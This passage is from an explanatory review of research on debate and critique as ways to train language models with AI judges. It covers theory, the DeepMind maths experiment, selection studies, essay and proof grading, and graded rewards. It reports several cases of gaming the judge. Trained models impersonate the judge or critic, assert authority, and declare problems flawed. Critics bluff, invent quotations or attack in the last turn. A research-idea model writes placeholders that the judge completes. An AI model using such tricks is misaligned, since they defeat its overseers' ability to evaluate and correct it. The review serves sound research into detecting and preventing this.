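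A random draw would not have misled her like this. The debaters chose what to show, and the judge in this model ignores that they chose it. They also could not claim "36 of the 40 schools have good records" and let the opponent challenge that. Kovařík and Carey list such high-level claims as one of the main things missing from their model, and think the success of real debates probably depends on them. The averaging argument relies on them too, because Alice has to commit to a figure for every school before anyone draws a school.

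### When the debaters don't know the judge

All of these results assume that the judge's standards are known. The honest debaters in the 2023 protocol, for example, can predict how people would answer any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overestimate what real systems can do.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* drops the assumption that the debaters know the judge. They know only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. In each round they face a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and hear a single yes-or-no verdict. Nobody tells them the true answer. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers they propose before they have learned what the judge's standards imply.

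In some cases, debaters in the usual competitive setup never learn the right answers, while two debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments to learn as much as possible about the judge. A debater trying to win has no reason to do this and may prefer an argument already known to work.

A wrong verdict from the judge can also lead to many mistakes by the learner. In some problems, the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge never errs, but at least some constant times d × k mistakes if the judge gets k rounds wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees true labels with k of them corrupted, the total is only k plus terms that grow more slowly. Over a long run, the error rate in ordinary online learning settles to the rate of bad labels, while in learning from debate it may stay well above the rate of bad verdicts.

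The paper notes that some other work lets the judge return a score. A score would give the debaters more information per round than a single bit, so they might learn the judge's standards faster. But nearly every human score would be slightly off, and the paper's bound on mistakes doesn't cover that case, because its model assumes that most verdicts are correct and a few are wrong.

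## Training models on debate scores

Only training runs show what real models learn from a judge's verdicts in debate, and in 2026 several teams carried out such runs or approximated them. In all of these experiments, each answer was either correct or incorrect, even where the reward was a fraction, such as 0.75 for a solution to a maths problem. The results therefore show how models respond to graded rewards, but applying them to graded answers takes a further argument.

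### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most complete experiment in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a competition-style maths problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. It cast eight votes on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's score was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

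The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and quickly passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one. In a companion post, Kenton and colleagues say they expect developers to train new models this way, with current models as judges. Even in coding, automatic tests don't measure some goals, such as whether other people can maintain the code. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens (fragments of words), far more than people can read quickly.

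The researchers had the correct answers, but in the main comparison they used them only to measure results. They compared debate with a baseline of ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge marked Alice's solution without seeing any criticism of it. They also ran a version in which an answer key replaced the judge, as a rough upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
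| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, or (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), but this is a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The calculation also pools three baseline runs with four debate runs that used different word limits and prompts. The answer-key figure comes from a single run.

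The more important difference came after the peak, when the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer with an answer key could stop the baseline run at its peak and lose only two points of accuracy by not using debate. But someone training a model to write research plans would have no answer key and would probably train past the peak without noticing.

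### The judge's correlation with the truth

To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. The formula is

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP counts correct answers that the judge accepts, TN wrong answers that it rejects, FP wrong answers that it accepts and FN correct answers that it rejects.

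Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of these and 90 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.72 and the MCC is 0.61. Now suppose the solutions become more persuasive but no more accurate, and the judge accepts 693 correct and 270 wrong. The average reward rises to 0.96, while the MCC falls to 0.22. These numbers are invented, but the baseline runs followed the same pattern. With debate, the reward rose less and the MCC held steady for much longer.

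In the baseline, Alice learned crude tricks. She inserted comments in which she impersonated the judge or Bob, adopted an authoritative tone, and declared some problems flawed. About 90% of her solutions included impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Alice faced a critic, she did not develop the same tricks, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge continued to work through her solutions step by step.

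Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why debate kept the judge accurate, but one of their side experiments may explain why hacking is so easy to learn without debate. With only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems, while the model trained with the AI judge lost less of its reward. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question.

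#### A weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Hacking set in faster, and the number of turns began to matter. The judge's MCC held up best when Alice could reply to Bob, less well with Bob's critique alone and worst with no critic. The weak judge with Alice's reply produced almost the same accuracy as the standard judge with Bob's critique alone. The reply showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the standard judge.

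The results improved even though the debaters behaved badly. Bob bluffed, invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and Alice answered with capitals and accusations of her own. Still, the exchange seemed to bring the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

#### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the prompt told Alice to give a wrong answer. She obeyed at first, and sometimes revealed that she was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, she ignored the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to roughly the usual peak, with or without a critic. Apparently, she could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. This is encouraging, but an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a dishonest habit learned in training. Kenton and colleagues left that harder case to future work.

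### Why the critics needed a word limit

The main results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. According to Kenton and colleagues, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. In the successful runs, Bob was told to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, and his reward was reduced in proportion to any excess. His hidden reasoning had no length limit.

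Kenton and colleagues think that Bob has a built-in advantage, because he sees Alice's solution before writing his critique, while she has to prepare for any objection he might choose. This advantage is partly deliberate. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob is allowed to lie as long as his attacks make her answers better. They conclude that without some limit to stop Bob from overwhelming the judge, hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training. But such a limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle error.

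They compare their results with another team's concurrent experiment, in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. That team trained a Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to easier maths problems. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first, then call it wrong in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy still rose.

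Those two findings are compatible, because this training compares each solution's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem. Suppose that harsh critiques cut the judge's acceptance of a correct solution from 90% to 30%, and of a wrong one from 40% to 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the correct one's average reward is still 0.2 higher than the wrong one's, so the proposer still learns to prefer it. Training could go wrong if the difference keeps shrinking, or if critics find it easier to attack good answers than bad ones.

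### When a critique helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, examines how a developer could tell in advance whether a critic will improve the judge's labels. The study involved no training. Debate produced better labels than consultancy for three of five pairs of models. The improvement appeared only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

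The researchers examined transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and recorded how often it had worked through the problem for itself.

| Task and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
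| Code, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Neither gain in the last two rows is statistically significant. In both rows, the judge did less of its own checking once a critic had spoken, and the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. Because both conditions failed for the same two pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more. Elasky and his co-authors also note that five pairs are too few to establish a general law. The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

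Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* added three pairs on maths problems in a June 2026 update and reported gains over consultancy on five of the eight pairs. For training, the more relevant comparison is with a judge who sees only the solution, since that is how ordinary RLAIF works. Debate does less well on that comparison, scoring about 0.05 to 0.19 higher on four pairs, with a difference between −0.05 and +0.01 on the other four. For gpt-oss on maths, debate seems to beat consultancy mainly because consultancy makes the judge less accurate. The judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after the proposer had also defended it and 0.746 after a debate.

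Judges also made errors by following their critics. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges probably often accepted the critics' claims without checking them.

In a comment, Julian Michael suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose yes and no verdicts are more evenly balanced. Elasky and colleagues answered that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point gap on the Qwen coding problems, where plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 points. Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" rather than an adversary, and they accepted that their format was not adversarial. This matters for training because the critics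 in their tests had no reward to pursue, whereas Bob's reward for persuading the judge eventually outweighed his instructions to be fair.

### Selecting from many samples

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating many answers and selecting those the judge scored highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and its score was the probability it gave to "yes".

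If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, the ideal outcome of training both sides is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique:

max over a of min over c of J(a, c).

Selection approaches this gradually. If there are N solutions and solution a has rank k, with rank N the best, then taking the best of n random draws selects it with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

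With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one is selected 18% of the time when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. Reversing the ranking in the same formula selects the critiques that do the most damage. Arcadia Alignment could therefore raise the pressure on one side while holding the other fixed, which is hard to do cleanly in a training run.

On competitive programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further. On visual logic puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a reply helped there too. For formal proofs in the Lean language, the reply lowered accuracy. Across all three kinds of task, selecting the most damaging critiques was no better, within the margin of error, than using the critic's ordinary ones. There were only 28 questions, and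 Arcadia Alignment says its method would miss small effects.

One transcript shows how a critique can lead a judge to the right verdict with a wrong number. A proposed program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. When the walker starts at the middle of three points in a row, the formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and four more on average to reach the other. An ordinary critique missed this error and left the judge's score at 0.59, while a stronger one claimed that the answer was 4 and brought the score down to 0. The critic's mistake doesn't matter if the judge only has to decide whether the program is correct, but a judge deciding how many marks to deduct would be relying on a false figure.

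A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with a reply.

### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's subclaims. They used reading-comprehension questions and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Larger models stood in for the human who checks the final subclaim.

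The models learned little. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the main run, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point barely changed. In the transcript that Guan and Hou print, the subclaims have little to do with the claim they are meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities are all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way gradient-based training works, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The prover hardly changed, so it never responded to the incentives, and the experiment could not show what behavior they would produce. Guan and Hou also list small models, shallow debates and noisy checking as likely causes. In addition, they trained the estimator to match the checker's labels, whereas in the original game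 the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The result does show that a theorem about an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a model can learn to reach it.

### Where the results conflict

The two maths experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate training reduces judge hacking or makes it worse. Word limits probably explain much of the difference, since the DeepMind critics also came to dominate debates without them. The difficulty of the problems may matter as well. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that beats only the wrong ones wins 5% of debates, and can win more only by attacking correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues say that the other team's model had largely mastered its problems before training began. In their own experiment, about a quarter of the validation solutions were still wrong at the peak, so an honest critic had more errors to find. The other team's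 main judge was also a small model, with 8 billion parameters, and was swayed by emotive language.

A second disagreement is over whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment saw no clear benefit from optimising it, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs a fixed critic did no better than having none, and sometimes did worse. The reason may be that choosing the best of 20 solutions, as Arcadia Alignment did, applies far less pressure than a full training run. It can only pick out tricks the model already uses, and it doesn't carry a trick from one question to the next. Over a long training run, the model can find a way past a fixed critic and then use it on every question. If this explanation is right, Arcadia Alignment's result applies better to the start of training than to the end.

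Replies to the critic made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests, helped only the weakened judge at DeepMind, and helped in some of Arcadia Alignment's tests but hurt in others. A judge that can check a solution without help presumably gains little from another turn of debate. That fits the first two results, and perhaps the third, because Arcadia Alignment's judge had to answer in one word. But the extra turns still helped on the programming problems when the group let that judge reason before answering, so the judge's strength can't be the whole explanation.

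The effect of a debate is hard to predict, even among capable judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A developer should therefore test the specific judge and critic on the intended task before training on their scores.

### What a vote share measures

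Six votes out of eight gave Alice a reward of 0.75. This number estimates how often the judge would call her answer correct if it saw the same exchange again. It may mean that her answer is probably right, but not that it is three-quarters as good as a perfect one, since a maths answer is either right or wrong. Arcadia Alignment explicitly interprets its judge's score the same way, as "its belief that the proposer is correct".

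A vote share can also be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, because repeated votes, like repeated debates, remove only the random part of the judge's error. When the true share is 0.75, a share based on eight votes has a standard error of about 0.15, and reducing this to 0.05 takes 75 votes. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, some combining different models, and found no significant gain in accuracy. But weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

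A simple model shows a further problem with graded answers. Suppose the education department asks an AI judge whether a school-meals plan is adequate, meaning worth at least 50 marks out of 100. Each time the judge reads the plan, it estimates the mark and votes yes if the estimate is 50 or more. The estimates are right on average but vary between readings. The table gives the expected share of yes votes for a consistent judge, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 5 marks, and for an inconsistent one, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 20.

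| True mark | Consistent judge | Inconsistent judge |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 55 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The consistent judge gives almost the same reward to a plan worth 70 as to one worth 90, so training would barely favour the better plan. The inconsistent judge separates them better, but only because it makes more mistakes. A good debate should make a judge more consistent, which moves the vote count towards zero or eight. That is right for a maths problem, but for a research plan it would remove most of the differences in reward between acceptable answers.

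The department could fix this by asking whether the plan deserves at least 6, 19, 31, 44, 56, 69, 81 and 94 marks, instead of asking eight times whether it is adequate. An accurate judge would say yes to the first six questions for a plan worth 75, so six yes votes out of eight would mean roughly three-quarters of the marks. The department could also ask for a mark eight times, average the replies, and record their spread separately as a measure of the judge's uncertainty. None of these experiments trained a model with either kind of score.

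### Training without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues call the transfer to tasks with no clear right answer the most critical open question. They warn that without an "objective truth anchor", a judge model may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers only a conjecture ("We hypothesize, but do not show here") about whether a critic would help with fuzzier tasks.

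In one respect, the maths experiments may understate what debate can do. The DeepMind judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of her reasoning. Even if Bob exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out the right answer, because flawed reasoning sometimes leads to the correct number. In a research plan, a bad step is itself a defect, so the judge could deduct marks for it without redoing the whole plan, although it would have to know how many to deduct.

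Reward hacking would be harder to detect on graded tasks, because the MCC requires a correct label for every answer. The natural replacement is the correlation between the reward and marks from a better source. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training. This check would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that fool both.

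Some human marking would still be necessary as a check. Experts could mark a random sample of plans early in training and another later. If the marks within each sample had a standard deviation of 15, the experts would need about 140 plans per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-mark fall in the average at the usual 5% significance level. A department could mark that many a few times during a training run, but not at every step.

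## Debate on essays, proofs and other graded work

Experts routinely grade essays, stories, research ideas and mathematical proofs on a scale, so researchers can compare an AI judge's scores on such work with human scores. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, but few used debate in which two sides argue before a judge. Some used critique, in which one model points out faults to help a writer or grader. Others used multi-agent discussion, in which several models read each other's answers and revise their own without taking sides. Many papers call this discussion "multi-agent debate", so a paper with "debate" in its title may not involve opposing sides.

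### An advocate and a skeptic mark school essays

*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of adversarial debate over a score. It scores each essay separately on traits such as ideas, organisation and conventions (spelling, grammar and punctuation). An advocate describes the essay's strengths on one trait, then a skeptic reads this and describes only the weaknesses. Neither may suggest a score. The judge reads both statements and gives a whole-number score. Only the judge sees example essays that human raters have scored, ideally one for each possible score. All three roles use the same kind of language model, with different instructions and no training for the task.

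The essays came from seventh-grade pupils writing about patience and tenth-grade pupils writing about laughter, and at least two trained raters had marked each one. Keramati and colleagues measured agreement with the raters by quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)²·O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)²·E(i, j).

Here O(i, j) is the share of essays that received i from one marker and j from the other. E(i, j) is the share we would expect if the two markers' scores were unrelated but each marker still gave each score as often as they actually did. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

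The formula can also be written as

κ = 2·Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²),

where x and y are the two markers' scores. The top line contains the covariance that predicts whether a little training will improve a model's answers. The bottom line adds a penalty for being stricter or more lenient than the other marker, which matters for a pupil's grade but not for training. If the experts' marks have a standard deviation of one point and a judge always gives one point less, κ is only 0.67.

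| Marker | Patience: ideas | Patience: conventions | Laughter: ideas | Laughter: conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with examples, GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Debate with examples, GPT-3.5 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 marking alone | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Statistical model trained on marked essays | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| One human rater against another | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

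GPT-5 appears to mark ideas about as well as a human rater on the patience essays and better than one on the laughter essays. Its marks were compared with the average of the raters' marks, which is steadier than any one rater's, so comparing its agreement directly with the agreement between two raters slightly favors GPT-5. If two raters agree at 0.69, a third rater of the same quality should agree with their average at about 0.75, which is what GPT-5 achieved on the patience essays. The same calculation gives 0.60 for the laughter essays, which GPT-5 exceeded. On conventions, GPT-5 did much worse than a human.

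These figures combine the effects of the debate and the marked examples. Keramati and colleagues also tested each part separately, apparently with GPT-4o-mini. Averaging their results over all the traits gives:

| What the judge sees | Patience essays | Laughter essays |
|---|---|---|
| Essay and marking criteria only | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Debate added | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Examples added | 0.45 | 0.50 |
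| Debate and examples added | 0.45 | 0.57 |

On the patience essays, debate made almost no difference on average. With examples, debate raised agreement on organisation from 0.47 to 0.64 but lowered agreement on ideas from 0.56 to 0.43. On the laughter essays, debate helped about as much as the examples did. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be noise.

Debate seemed to help with essays at the ends of the scale, to which AI judges tend to give middling marks. Among essays about patience that at least one rater had given the lowest or highest mark for a trait, a single judge came within a point of that mark 48% of the time. Using a separate judge for each trait, with examples, raised this to 75%, and adding debate raised it to 80%.

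The errors are more worrying. Keramati and colleagues examined 173 cases in which the human raters roughly agreed but the system was more than a point away from their average, and in 146 of them its mark was too low. The most common cause, in 56 cases, was that the judge adopted the framing of the debate, and 50 of these marks were too low. In another 30 cases the judge accepted a false or unsupported claim from the debate. In 46 others it mistook placeholders such as "@PERSON", which hide pupils' details, for mistakes by the pupil. The skeptic had no reward for lowering marks, which would have given it a reason to exaggerate. Apparently, telling it to mention only weaknesses and letting it speak last were enough to bias the judge.

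In a version that gave the judge two threads of argument, adding a second round reduced agreement on ideas in the laughter essays from 0.57 to 0.17.

### Critics that help a writer improve

A critic doesn't have to lower anyone's mark to earn a reward. In Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the critic earns its reward by helping a writer revise. This is critique, not debate. Training the critic takes four steps:

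1. The writer, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, drafts a response.
2. The critic, which starts as a copy of the same model, writes four different critiques of that draft.
3. The writer revises the draft four times, once for each critique.
4. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, draft, critique and revision together. It considers whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether the revision still fits the task. It then gives a score from 1 to 10.

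The critic learns to produce critiques that score higher than the other three for the same draft. The writer then trains on its own revisions. A judge that can't see the critique compares each revision with the original draft, and the writer learns to prefer revisions that won. In the full version, the critic and writer take turns training for three rounds.

Rewarding the critic for how much its criticism improves the work avoids some of the bad incentives in a contest over marks. The critic should get little reward for a quibble that leads to no improvement. The writer has no reason to plant errors for the critic to fix, because its own training doesn't reward the size of the improvement.

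Kim and colleagues tested the writer on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, and on two parts of HelloBench, which tests long responses. AI judges scored the writer's responses on both benchmarks.

| How the writer was trained | WritingBench | HelloBench, open-ended questions | HelloBench, creative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.3 | 34.9 | 39.1 |
| With critiques from an untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.4 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
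| With critiques from a trained critic | 76.0 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Critic and writer trained in turn | 76.7 | 39.8 | 54.6 |

The large untrained critic already produced about 70% of the full WritingBench gain. HelloBench scores typically varied by two or three points between sets of outputs, so the smaller differences there are uncertain. On research reports, the full method raised the share of reference points the writer covered from 71.9% to 76.1%.

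The content of the critiques mattered. Before the writer was trained, revising with the trained critic's feedback raised the WritingBench score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for revising without feedback and 0.6 for revising with a critique of a different text. In a separate test, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the resulting revisions were hardly any better on average. Rewarding critiques for looking good would therefore miss much of what makes them useful.

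People also preferred the trained writer. Three annotators compared anonymous responses to 50 WritingBench prompts. The majority preferred the writer trained with the single-stage critic to the original model on 42 prompts, with 5 ties. The majority preferred the version trained in turn to the single-stage version on 36 prompts, and preferred the single-stage version on 5. These results are more informative than a judge's agreement with people measured before training, because the writer had already trained on an AI judge's choices.

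### Better creative work, but less variety

Multi-agent discussion can improve the average quality of creative work while making the results more alike. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model answer the same prompt, read one another's answers and revise their own twice. The same model then chose a final answer. Compared with a single attempt, this raised Qwen3-8B's average quality score from 66.5 to 74.0 on scientific ideas and from 64.2 to 76.3 on creative problem-solving. An AI judge gave the scores, and on 120 pairs of answers it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

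To measure variety, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the process and compared the final answers in groups of five. They used the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct answers in a group. It is 1 if all five are identical and 5 if they have nothing in common. Discussion lowered the score for both models on all four tests, but only by 1% to 9%, and several of these drops are about the size of the variation between groups. The largest drop, from 2.69 to 2.44, was for Gemma's scientific ideas. Picking the best of five separate answers had little effect on variety, so the discussion probably caused most of the loss.

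The loss of variety can also be avoided. Nguyen and colleagues gave each copy of the model a lasting way of thinking, such as looking for analogies, and showed it only the two answers least like its own. Gemma's scientific ideas became more varied, with their Vendi score rising to 3.51, and their quality barely changed. On 35 of 40 prompts, human annotators found this method's answers more varied than those from ordinary discussion.

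Variety matters for training as well as for readers, because a model learns slowly when its attempts all earn similar rewards. Nguyen and colleagues did not test opposing debaters. Such debaters have a reason to differ from each other within a debate, but they could still all learn to write what one judge likes.

### Partial credit for proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model on graded scores for mathematical proofs. Their method is critique. A verifier reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the logic is sound but there are minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. Mathematicians marked an initial set of proofs on the same scale. For a proof that they had given s, the verifier's reward for a score of s′ was

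1 − |s′ − s|.

As when debaters propose rival numbers, this rule favours the median. If there is a 55% chance that experts would give a proof full marks and a 45% chance that they would give it zero, the verifier does best by giving it full marks. Averaging the verifier's scores over several readings may reduce this effect, but only if those scores sometimes differ.

The verifier can also earn the reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings came from the same meta-verifier that the verifier had been trained to satisfy,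 which makes the improvement less certain.

The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. If the model submits a worthless proof, it earns 0.24 for correctly explaining what is wrong with it and nothing for claiming that it is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

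Shao and colleagues updated the verifier as the proof-writing model improved. They collected new proofs, had the verifier criticise each one many times and used the meta-verifier to discard false objections. Each proof received the lowest score that enough valid critiques supported, or full marks if no valid objection remained. This process replaced human marking entirely in the last two rounds.

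For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematical experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The system had trained on the verifier's scores and searched for proofs that maximised them, so the experts' marks are good evidence that a graded score can stay reliable under heavy optimisation. Some of the other results, including those on problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad, were marked by the system's own verifier and can't support that conclusion.

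Proofs suit debate unusually well, because partial credit mostly reflects errors that a mathematician can point to. Even so, general-purpose models often judge them badly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that the average rate at which models caught flawed proofs was 12.3 percentage points lower when they also had to identify the faults correctly. By this stricter standard, gpt-oss-120B, the judge in Kim and colleagues' experiment, recognised over 95% of valid proofs but caught only 32% of flawed ones. It may judge writing better than mathematics, but a judge that misses most flaws would reward many flawed proofs.

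### Forecasts and contested questions

Forecasting has an advantage over essays because forecasts can eventually be scored against real events, which the models' arguments can't change. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested multi-agent discussion on forecasts. Discussion among three copies of the same model didn't improve accuracy, but discussion among different models seemed to. A likely reason is that copies of one model add little new information to the discussion. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) therefore deliberately gives the participants different information.

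Debates about policy and values seldom have such a reference. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI systems argued opposing sides of factual claims about COVID-19 before judges. AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. The subject was contentious, but the claims were still true or false. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also had debaters argue opposing sides, but on subjective and moral questions. Its judge was a language model, so the results show which arguments persuade a model but not whether people would consider the winning answer better.

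*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared AI judges' scores for the quality of debate speeches with human ratings, but did not run any debates. Larger models often agreed with people but were harsher, especially on weak speeches. Such a judge might rank the speeches correctly while exaggerating the difference in quality between good and bad ones.

Debate may also be least reliable on tasks that require subjective judgement, where graded answers are most common. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) looked at 19 comparisons, mostly of whether exchanges with a critic improved a model's answers. The exchanges tended to help, often by 8 to 16 percentage points, when the critic could run a calculation or a test. When checking required subjective judgement, the effects were mixed or negative, because a critic without evidence tended to invent faults that the other model then accepted. The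 false claims that misled the essay judge look like the same problem.

### Agreement before training and after it

A judge can agree closely with people on existing work and still give scores that fail when used to train a model. Suppose experts' marks for a set of essays have a standard deviation of one point. A judge gives each essay the expert's mark plus half a point for every standard deviation by which its tone is more confident than average. If confidence and quality are unrelated in these essays, κ is 0.89, better than the agreement between the human raters in any of the essay results above. But a model that learned to write six standard deviations more confidently would gain three points without improving its essays. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises the judge's score, which the pupils who wrote about patience were not trying to discover.

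This happened in *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to propose research ideas. An AI judge compared each idea with one from a published paper on the same question and gave a reward of 1 if the main method matched and 0 if it didn't. The model learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea, compared its own version with the published one and declared a match. No test on ordinary research proposals would have revealed this weakness, because researchers don't submit proposals with the idea missing.

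Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with two analysts, who discuss whether the methods match, and an evaluator, who decides. They call this a debate, but the analysts have the same role and may change their minds, so it is closer to multi-agent discussion. On 177 examples labelled by experts, the share of rewards that were undeserved fell from 15% to zero. That result is probably too optimistic, because the researchers used the same examples to choose the design. The new judge also accepted only 30% of the true matches, which means at most 53 ideas, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

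The trained model still did fairly well with human experts, who rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5. Its average scores were higher than the original model's for novelty (3.43 versus 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38 versus 2.93), but lower for feasibility (3.13 versus 3.29). Some of the gain in novelty may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it picked as most novel.

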